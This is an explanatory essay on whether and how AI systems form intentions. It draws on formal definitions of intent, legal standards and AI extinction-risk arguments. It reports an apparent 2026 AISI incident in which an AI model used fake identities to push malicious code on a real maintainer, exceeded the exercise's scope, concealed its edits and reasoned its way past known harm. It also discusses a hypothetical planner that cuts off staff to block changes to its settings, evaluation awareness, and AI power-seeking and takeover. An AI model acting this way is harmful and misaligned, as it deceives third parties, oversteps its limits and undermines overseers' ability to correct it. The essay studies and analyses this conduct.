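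This is another answer to Searle, and it differs from the case of the water AI, where the harm was not part of the goal. A chatbot that plays a poisoner may choose each step because it leads to the poisoning, and it would then intend the harm in the functional sense. Or it may choose each step only because a poisoner in a story would take it, without representing any result outside the story. In both cases, it could take the same steps and poison the same number of people.

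The equivalence holds for a given act, but the two systems might behave differently over a longer period. A model that is playing a part may drop it when the conversation changes, whereas a system with a settled goal would keep pursuing it. Suppose a plan takes 100 steps, and the role-playing model has a 5 per cent chance of dropping the part at each one. It would complete the plan about 0.6 per cent of the time. A system with a 0.1 per cent chance of abandoning its goal at each step would complete it about 90 per cent of the time. For an act that takes a single step, such as sending one disastrous command, the two systems would be almost equally likely to finish.

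## How an AI's intent is judged, in experiments and in law

A chatbot that plays a poisoner and a system that is trying to poison someone may take the same steps, so observing a single act isn't enough to tell them apart. Researchers have to find out how the system would have acted under different conditions. Courts have a similar difficulty with people and have developed rules for cases where intent is absent or can't be proved.

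### Predicting a machine by its aims

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. People can use physics to predict how a stone will fall, and they can predict that an alarm clock will ring by assuming that it works as designed. For more complicated things, they can take the *intentional stance*, treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A chess player who assumes that a computer wants to win can predict that it will move its queen out of danger, without having to follow every electron in the machine. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour people can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs and desires.

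Dennett's approach distinguishes the two power-grid controllers that burned out a worn line by mistake. If someone blocked the usual line, the planner would look for another route, but the controller with the fixed rule would not. Saying that the fixed-rule controller "wants" to supply the east would therefore lead to a false prediction.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) recommends a version of this approach for chatbots: reasoning about AI psychology in human terms. It proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, asking what such a character would want is a good way to predict what the chatbot will do.

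However, very different beliefs and desires can lead to the same prediction about behaviour. An AI that attacks someone's computer may think the person is fictional, or it may know the person is real and give this no weight. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Would it have acted anyway?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turned this idea into mathematics. Suppose an agent picks the act *a* because it has the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. Roughly, the agent intends to affect an outcome *O* by doing *a* if there is some other act *b* for which

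EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have made it).

In other words, if the outcome were going to happen anyway, the agent would have no remaining reason to prefer *a*.

Invented scores for the grid planner illustrate this. In one case, the planner has the maintenance record and sends full power through the worn line. This scores 100 because it meets the evening's demand, while sending less power would score 80. The line fails after midnight, when scoring has ended. In the other case, the planner overloads a line to cut off the control room, whose staff are about to change the planner's settings. The overload scores 85. Running the line normally would score 60 if the staff changed the settings, but 90 if they couldn't.

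| Act and outcome | Score of the act | Best alternative | Best alternative if the outcome were guaranteed | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full power; the line fails after midnight | 100 | 80 | 80 | No |
| Full power; the evening's demand is met | 100 | 80 | 100 | Yes |
| Overload; the control room loses contact | 85 | 60 | 90 | Yes |

If the line in the first row were guaranteed to fail anyway, the planner would still send full power to meet the demand, so the failure is a side effect. In the last row, if the control room were guaranteed to lose contact anyway, the planner would have no reason to cause the overload, so the loss of contact is intended. If the overload also cut power to a thousand nearby homes, the planner would not have intended that, because that alone would not stop the staff from changing the planner's settings.

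The simple test fails when an agent has two reasons for an action, each sufficient on its own. Suppose overloading the line loses the planner 5 points but brings two separate benefits, worth 30 and 10. If either benefit were guaranteed, the planner would still overload the line to get the other, so the test would imply that it intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by guaranteeing several outcomes together, while requiring that the set include no unnecessary outcomes. With both benefits guaranteed, overloading the line would only lose the planner 5 points, so it would not do it, and the test implies that it intended both.

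Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed a related definition of intent that applies to systems that learn from data. They used it to infer the intentions of language models and of agents trained by trial and error. To test whether a model intends an outcome, a researcher can give it a choice, then repeat the choice with that outcome guaranteed either way, and see whether the model switches.

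These definitions don't mention consciousness, so they apply to the machines that Searle said had no motivation. But they require a good account of the system's values and its beliefs about how the world works, which researchers usually have to infer from its behaviour. A guarantee is also useless as a test if the model doesn't believe it. If a model's choices vary between runs, as many models' did in the nuclear scenarios, researchers need enough runs to compare how often it makes each choice.

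### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the tests consisted of 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

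In 10 of the runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe.

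Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. In several runs, an error in the instructions led it to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But it also exceeded that scope in some runs where it had what it needed. AISI calls the deception a by-product of pursuing the task. Under the definitions above, it looks more like a means, since the model would presumably have had no use for the fake identities if the maintainer had accepted the code at once.

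The model's intent toward real people is harder to determine, because it called the people it targeted "personas". It intended to deceive real people if it believed they were real, but if it took them for characters in the exercise, it had no such intent and the danger to real people was a mistake. Similarly, Anscombe's man can intentionally saw a plank without intentionally sawing Smith's plank, if he doesn't know it is Smith's.

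In a passage from its technical report that the software developer Simon Willison quoted, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The institute said its analysis up to then gave a mixed picture.

### Replaying the attack with different facts

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI then replayed the incident with different information. When an agent works for a long time, its software condenses the work so far into a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. The researchers produced such a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they let the model continue,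 with another AI system simulating the internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. After about four clarifications, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. (Preparing an attack counted as continuing.) When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

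The samples are small, but the difference is far too large to be chance. With 95 per cent confidence, the rate was at least 89 per cent with clarifications alone and between about 3 and 31 per cent with the prohibition. The model responded much more to an instruction than to facts about who would be hurt. If it had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional, the clarifications should have stopped it.

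The result is evidence that the model did not simply make a mistake, but it does not show that the model weighed the harm and accepted it. Asking about harm draws the model's attention to it, and the model may not have considered it otherwise. People also fail to use what they know, as when someone knows that a colleague is on holiday but rings the colleague's office out of habit. Depending on the model tested, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The model may therefore have acted knowingly in Shah and colleagues' broad sense, even if what it "knew" played no part in choosing the attack.

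When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. The most common one, in about nine answers out of ten, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although the year was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model also reached that conclusion more often as the task went on.

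They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tended to reach whatever conclusion would let it finish the task acceptably. They suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when this required a false conclusion, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this. Such a tendency would make it harder to distinguish a mistake from an intentional wrong, because the goal would have partly caused the false belief.

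In separate incidents during Anthropic's own tests, the model had a better excuse. According to Anthropic, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. However, Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's investigation also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

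Other models showed the same gap between words and actions. Six of the seven in AISI's main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. They also tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six models in 8 per cent or fewer.

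The replays changed the facts about the victim but left the attack just as useful. A direct test of purpose would be to give the model the protected data, or guarantee that it would get the data, and see whether it dropped the attack. The model probably would drop it. When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack in the wider set of scenarios, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, which is what we would expect if the attack was only a means to solving the challenge.

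### The lesson of the signing apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warned against reading human motives into AI behaviour. They compared research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that developers did not want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs copied what his teachers had just signed.

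Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the AI research of 2025. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked proper controls, and used words such as "wants" and "pretends" without a theory of what would count as evidence for them. For example, a transcript in which a model writes about hiding something may show only that the prompt led it to write that kind of story.

This criticism applies only partly to the July incident. The model tried to deceive a real person although no one had written a prompt to provoke it, and the replays used repeated runs, several models and changed conditions. But "motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology. Järviniemi and colleagues showed that the model's errors all favoured finishing the task. Training could have caused this by strengthening lines of reasoning that led to finished tasks, without the model having anything like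 a wish to fool itself. The researchers also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect how it selected its actions.

The warning also doesn't justify assuming that a machine has no intentions. Terrace's discovery depended on an alternative explanation that he could check against the films. The alternative explanation for Mythos 5's behavior, that it merely mistook real people for fictional ones, has also been checked and held up poorly.

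### Models that suspect a test

Experiments like these are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is in one, because the suspicion could bias the results in either direction. If the model thinks the victims are simulated, it may attack more readily than it would in real life, so the test would overstate the danger. If it thinks someone is testing its values, it may behave better than usual, so the test would understate the danger.

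GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of the simulated scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays. Models can also mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent for how often a model did this during real use inside the company. A developer who dismissed bad behaviour whenever a model thought it was in a simulation would therefore ignore some real attacks.

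Mythos 5 considered that its alignment might be under test in only 2 per cent of the scenarios, although it identified the scenarios' purpose in 45 per cent of cases when asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models suspected such a test much more often and attacked much less. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement.

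Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. For suspicion to explain the whole fall in the attack rate, from 60 to 0.3 per cent, Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect a test in about 99.5 per cent of runs. That is a lot, but a model may suspect a test without writing so in its reasoning, and suspicion could easily account for part of the fall.

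Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for suspicion that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. This is a serious gap because readers cannot tell from the percentage alone whether to raise or lower their estimate of the danger.

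### The guilty mind

Criminal law usually requires a harmful act and a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), which many US states have drawn on, distinguishes four mental states. A person may act *purposely*, aiming to cause the harm; *knowingly*, practically certain that the harm will follow; *recklessly*, consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk; or *negligently*, failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

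A human engineer running the power grid would have acted purposely if they overloaded the line to cause an outage. If they expected the line to fail but sent the power anyway, they would have acted knowingly or recklessly, depending on how certain the failure seemed. If they never looked at the maintenance record, they might have been negligent.

The law does not always separate goals and means from foreseen side effects as sharply as the formal definitions do. Under the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury in England may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain to result from his actions and he knew this. A man who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on its cargo could therefore be guilty of murdering the passengers, even though their deaths do not help him get the money.

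Under the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, courts may treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated look a little like wilful blindness. But the doctrine requires a deliberate effort to avoid the truth, and the replays show only a pattern of biased conclusions.

No court could convict Mythos 5, because an AI system is not a legal person. A prosecutor would have to look for a guilty mind in a human being, but neither AISI's researchers nor Anthropic wanted anyone attacked. If the code had ruined someone's business, there might have been no defendant with the state of mind needed for a crime that requires intent.

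### Liability without intent

Civil law, under which victims sue for compensation, depends much less on intent. In a *negligence* claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Under his test, failing to take the precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*.

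Suppose that a delay between software updates would cost a grid company $1 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $500 million blackout from 1 to 0.2 per cent. The delay would prevent an expected loss of $4 million a year, so a company that skipped it would be negligent by Hand's formula, whether or not the software intended to cause a blackout.

For catastrophes, the formula is only as reliable as the probability estimate used in it. Biosecurity experts and forecasters gave widely different estimates of the annual risk of a severe human-caused epidemic. If such an epidemic cost $1 trillion, removing a risk of 0.005 per cent would be worth $50 million a year, and removing a risk of 1 per cent would be worth $10 billion. A court deciding whether a developer had spent enough on safety could find respectable experts on either side.

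*Strict liability* avoids that dispute, because the victim doesn't have to show carelessness. Someone who keeps a tiger or blasts rock with explosives generally has to pay for the resulting injuries, however careful they were. If the same rule applied to dangerous AI, developers would have to decide for themselves which precautions were worth the cost. The victim would still have to prove causation, which is difficult when a person has acted between the AI and the harm, as Hart and Honoré's rule suggests. A company also can't pay more than it has. One with $20 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only 2 per cent of it, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

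Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), law professors at Yale, apply these ideas to AI in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*. They argue that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so a law that requires intent may let people escape liability by using an AI in place of a human employee. In American defamation law, for example, a public figure has to show that the speaker knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a politician may have neither state of mind, and its developer may never have seen the statement.

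One proposal is to judge AI by objective standards. The law could treat a program as if it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could hold the people who design, deploy and use the program to a standard of conduct, such as reasonable care or, for some activities, a stricter duty. Under either approach, people and companies are responsible for the program and have to manage the risks it creates.

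The proposal depends little on its premise that machines lack intentions. Some researchers would reject that premise, since a planner that overloads a line to protect its settings has an intention by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. But even if machines have intentions, they would be hard to prove. AISI needed hundreds of replays and unusual access to study the beliefs behind one attack, and the answer is still uncertain. Few victims could afford such an investigation. The stronger objection is that presuming an AI intends every foreseeable consequence repeats Sidgwick's definition of intention, which erases the difference between a side effect and a chosen means. That difference may not matter for compensation, but it would matter to an engineer working out what went wrong.

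### Two state laws on catastrophic harm

California and New York both have laws on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage these risks and to report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's.

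| | California's SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| Weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The creation or use of such a weapon |
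| Acts by the AI without meaningful human oversight | A cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | Conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it |
| Escape from control | Evading the control of the developer or user | No separate category |
| Harm through another person's act | No separate clause, but the developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm | Counts only if the developer's activity was a substantial factor, and the harm was foreseeable and reasonably preventable |

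The weapons category does not require intent on the AI's part. It covers a chatbot that gives expert help, whether the chatbot does so because it answers every chemistry question or because it intends to help an attack. However, California excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this type. This exclusion resembles the comparison researchers make when they measure uplift.

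The first New York version dealt with the attacker's choice more explicitly. A person's decision to use a weapon did not by itself settle whether the developer was responsible. The clause also mattered more there, because that version prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The current laws mostly require developers to plan, publish and report, so these laws can cover a risk without establishing who would be to blame for the harm.

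The category of acts that would be crimes "if a human did it" is the most interesting for the question of intent, because murder and theft require particular states of mind. Someone applying the law has to imagine a human who behaved like the AI and then decide what that human was thinking. The wording leaves open whether to give the imaginary human the intention that the AI's behaviour suggests, much as Ayres and Balkin propose, or to ask what the system itself represented. The second reading would lead back to replays and guaranteed outcomes.

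The choice could decide whether the law covers a disaster. Suppose the grid planner lacked the maintenance record and caused a blackout that killed 60 people. A human who made the same honest mistake would not have committed murder, so the deaths would probably fall outside the current definition of catastrophic risk, unless the planner had also evaded control. If the planner had expected the deaths and sent the power anyway, the definition might cover them, because in California a person can commit murder by consciously disregarding a danger to human life. New York's original version covered more, since it included crimes of gross negligence.

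The current definitions therefore leave out many accidents, including a false warning that helps start a war. They also barely cover failed attempts. California's law requires developers to report a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried and failed to deceive a software maintainer rather than its developer, so the same conduct in ordinary use would probably not have met that part of the definition.

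## Whether human extinction requires something that is trying to cause it

Under California's law, an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people can count as a catastrophe. Extinction would mean the deaths of about 8 billion people, including those on remote islands and in submarines. The main reason to think that something would have to be trying to cause extinction is that it is hard to imagine an accident reaching all of them.

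Public discussion often assumes that human extinction would require something trying to cause it. In September 2026, after AI researchers said publicly that AI might kill everyone within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two broad paths. Either people turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they lose control of it and "rogue" versions destroy humanity. The hostile aim belongs to a person in the first path and usually to the AI in the second.

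An aim might matter so much because an attacker could keep killing survivors. Suppose a disaster kills 99 per cent of humanity, leaving 80 million people. An accident would then be over, but an attacker could strike again. If each new strike killed 99 per cent of those remaining, 800,000 people would be left after the second strike, 8,000 after the third and 80 after the fourth. Nearly all the deaths happen in the first strike, but extinction depends on whether the last few thousand people die, and only an attacker would deliberately seek them out.

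### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer also describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and counted only the death of every human as extinction.

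The team expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The explosions could not hit everyone, and burning the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The team found pathogens more worrying. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave fewer than 3,000, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in 2.7 million. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could come close to this, and that AI could spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves, and if 1 per cent of humanity avoided infection, 80 million people would survive.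 To cause extinction, the AI would also have to find and kill them. The team could not say whether this was likely, but did not rule it out.

The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. If AI only sped up ordinary global warming, people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a "true extinction threat", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, although the team was unsure what AI would contribute.

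Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. an objective to cause extinction;
2. control over the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer wrote that "none of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident." The report finds extinction implausible in these scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

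The "actor" can be a person or a machine, so the finding does not imply that the AI itself must intend anything. A person could have the objective and use an obedient AI to pursue it. Vermeer also thinks that someone could unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities. The AI would then intend to kill everyone even though no human did, and many people would call that an accident.

### Routes without an attempt

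Vermeer says his team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try, so every scenario began with an attempt. The results are good evidence that extinction would be hard to cause on purpose, and it would probably be harder still to cause by accident with the same tools. But someone looking for accidental routes would start instead with physical processes that could kill everyone, then ask what could set each one off.

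For the climate scenario, the team gave a reason that does not depend on their starting point. According to The Sociable, they argued that nobody could make enough of the gases unintentionally, because the work would have to be hidden from human observers. Hiding the work would be intentional, but the purpose need not be to kill anyone. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer and warms the climate. Much of it came from eastern China, where manufacturers were apparently using it to make cheap insulating foam. They had reason to hide the gas because it was banned, but they were not trying to warm the planet.

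The same case supports RAND's practical point. At that rate, releasing 300 million tonnes would take about 23,000 years, yet scientists noticed the emissions within a few years, and emissions fell once the Chinese authorities acted. Since people can detect a release thousands of times smaller than one that would cause extinction, an accidental release could become that large only if they failed to act on what they found.

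Other dangers fall outside the three that RAND studied. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* includes a catastrophic physics accident among the possible human causes of extinction. Some scientists feared such an accident before the first nuclear test, which they thought might ignite the atmosphere. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Such bacteria might evade immune systems and natural predators, and kill people and many kinds of plants and animals. The scientists thought that building them was probably at least ten years away, though AI could shorten that time. A laboratory could make them for medical research and let them escape without intending any harm, and they would keep spreading without anyone's help.

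Neither example shows that accidental extinction is likely. As ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened, so estimates of its probability are deeply uncertain. That uncertainty limits what anyone can conclude from RAND's failure to find an accidental route.

Other species have died out without anything trying to kill them. In a *Noema* magazine essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues discuss the Late Devonian period, when plants, which have no aims, spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped to cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species disappeared. But the animals of the time could not monitor the air or build shelters, as humans can, and the changes took far longer than a human lifetime.

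Richards and colleagues use the example to argue that superior intelligence is not the usual cause of extinctions. They think a superintelligent AI is very unlikely to wipe people out, partly because AI depends on people to run power plants, make chips and lay cables, and would presumably recognise this. An AI with no aims would not recognise its dependence, but the damage it could do would still be limited, because it would stop running if it killed enough of the people who maintained it. This limit applies only to harm that requires the AI to keep running, so it would not stop a gas or microbe that had already been released.

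RAND's own report describes another route to extinction, in which a catastrophe could leave enough survivors to continue the species but make them much more vulnerable to the next disaster, such as a volcanic eruption. Suppose the survivors need 1,000 years to recover, and each century until then carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills them all. The chance of extinction is then about 10 per cent, even if nobody intended either disaster.

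The 1 per cent figure is invented and may be much too high. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, mostly in small numbers and with simple tools. If the risk from nature had been above about 0.1 per cent per century, they would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of lasting this long. At 0.1 per cent per century, the risk over the 1,000 years would be only about 1 per cent. This record is biased evidence, however, because only a species that survived can look back on it. Survivors living on a damaged planet might also be worse off than their ancestors were. This route therefore shows that extinction does not strictly require intent, but it probably accounts for little of the risk from any one accident.

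### An AI that can take its time

Critics of the RAND study replied that an AI would not need to kill everyone at once. People who seize power by force usually kill only enough of their subjects to make further resistance seem pointless. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about 9 million, surrendered. An AI that had gained control of the world in this way could build robots to replace its human maintainers and eliminate isolated communities over centuries.

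The Dutch figure exaggerates how easy conquest is, since it leaves out more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the invasion and the threat of the army already in the country. But what came next supports the critics. Once the occupiers controlled the country, they deported and murdered about three-quarters of its Jewish population. The occupation ended because outside armies defeated Germany, and if an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside armies to defeat it.

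This reply weakens RAND's claim that extinction would be hard to achieve, because an AI that already rules has much less need to hide or act quickly. It also changes what the AI has to intend, since an AI could take power to protect some unrelated project, with no plans for humanity. Later it might kill people because they kept interfering, which would be intended harm. Or it might cover the farmland with machinery, much as the electricity-maximising AI took a town's water, and the resulting deaths would be a side effect. In the second case, the AI would have intended to take power but would have caused extinction without aiming to.

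*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study that Vermeer co-wrote, examines a different kind of crisis. It reports on four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" exercise, in which participants acted as senior US national security officials responding to an AI emergency. Governments have reason to prepare for such an emergency whether or not it could end in extinction.

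### Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking

The case for intent can be made without relying on particular weapons. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke his argument about AI taking power from humanity by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness | 65% |
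| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that would, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

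Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022. The first two steps now look close to certain because AI has advanced so much since then. Setting both to 100 per cent and leaving the others unchanged gives about 10 per cent.

Carlsmith's argument requires an AI that seeks power, but not one that aims to kill people. The AI may harm people because they threaten its plans or compete with it for resources. Seeking power is a weaker condition than RAND's condition, an objective to cause extinction, partly because Carlsmith's argument ends with people losing power but not necessarily dying.

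Carlsmith also explains why he concentrates on AI that seeks power. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up. Similarly, an AI that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power when people intervene. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people wouldn't notice and correct the problem before it became existential. This is a better argument than RAND's for the importance of intent, because it applies to technologies that nobody has thought of yet.

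If Carlsmith is right that power-seeking is the main route to the worst outcomes, the probability of those outcomes depends heavily on whether AI systems will seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has shown that AI systems will seek power to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might likewise find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity to get it. A slight misalignment, such as valuing green tea a little too highly, would not make it willing. Those who expect a takeover need to show that AI systems will care far too little about what happens to people.

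Thorstad doubts this partly because language models understand morality well. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, as an AI does in one of Stuart Russell's examples. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That is weak evidence of how an AI would act. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that its attack would harm a real person, but it carried on. In Thorstad's favour, inserting malicious code is far less harmful than giving everyone cancer, so evidence that models sometimes ignore harm to one person does not show that they would ignore harm to everyone.

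Carlsmith had already found a related weakness in his own argument in a February 2025 essay, where he wrote that his earlier work had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. Whether an AI seeks power depends on all its options, including how likely it is to succeed, what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be and how satisfied it would be if it behaved. He thinks that existing AI agents already have many of the planning abilities and motives that power-seeking requires. It is less clear that seeking power would be worth it to them, unless an AI could take over easily and in many different ways. An AI might therefore form the intent to seek power only once it has the opportunity, without any change in its goals.

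### People who resist on an AI's behalf

Carlsmith's comparison with nuclear contamination assumes that people will want to stop the harm. Even if an AI doesn't resist correction, its owners and users may. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained. This happened without any action by the model. It was a minor commercial decision, and OpenAI could have refused, but people would have much stronger reasons to defend a system that ran their business or paid their pension.

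Some of the obstacles to correction that Carlsmith describes for power-seeking AI would apply equally to an AI that sought nothing, because they come from how people behave. Developers may carry on after a warning because they think the risk is lower than others do, or because they will accept more risk for profit. That puts pressure on more cautious competitors to follow. People may also be unwilling to accept a remedy as drastic as shutting down the internet. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and senior politicians were paying attention by the late 1960s, yet the problem is still getting worse, even though carbon dioxide does not resist being removed.

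Suppose a system will do irreversible damage after ten years, and people try to shut it down once a year. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.1 per cent. If the system's owners and customers fight every attempt and cut its chance of success to 10 per cent, the chance that all ten fail rises to about 35 per cent. It would be the same if the AI itself resisted with equal effect.

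The people defending the system would also die in an extinction, and most of them would probably change sides once they saw it coming. An AI that did not need people could keep resisting to the end. Human resistance is therefore unlikely to lead to extinction if the danger becomes obvious in time. It is more likely to lead to disempowerment, because some people may expect to benefit from the system while it lasts.

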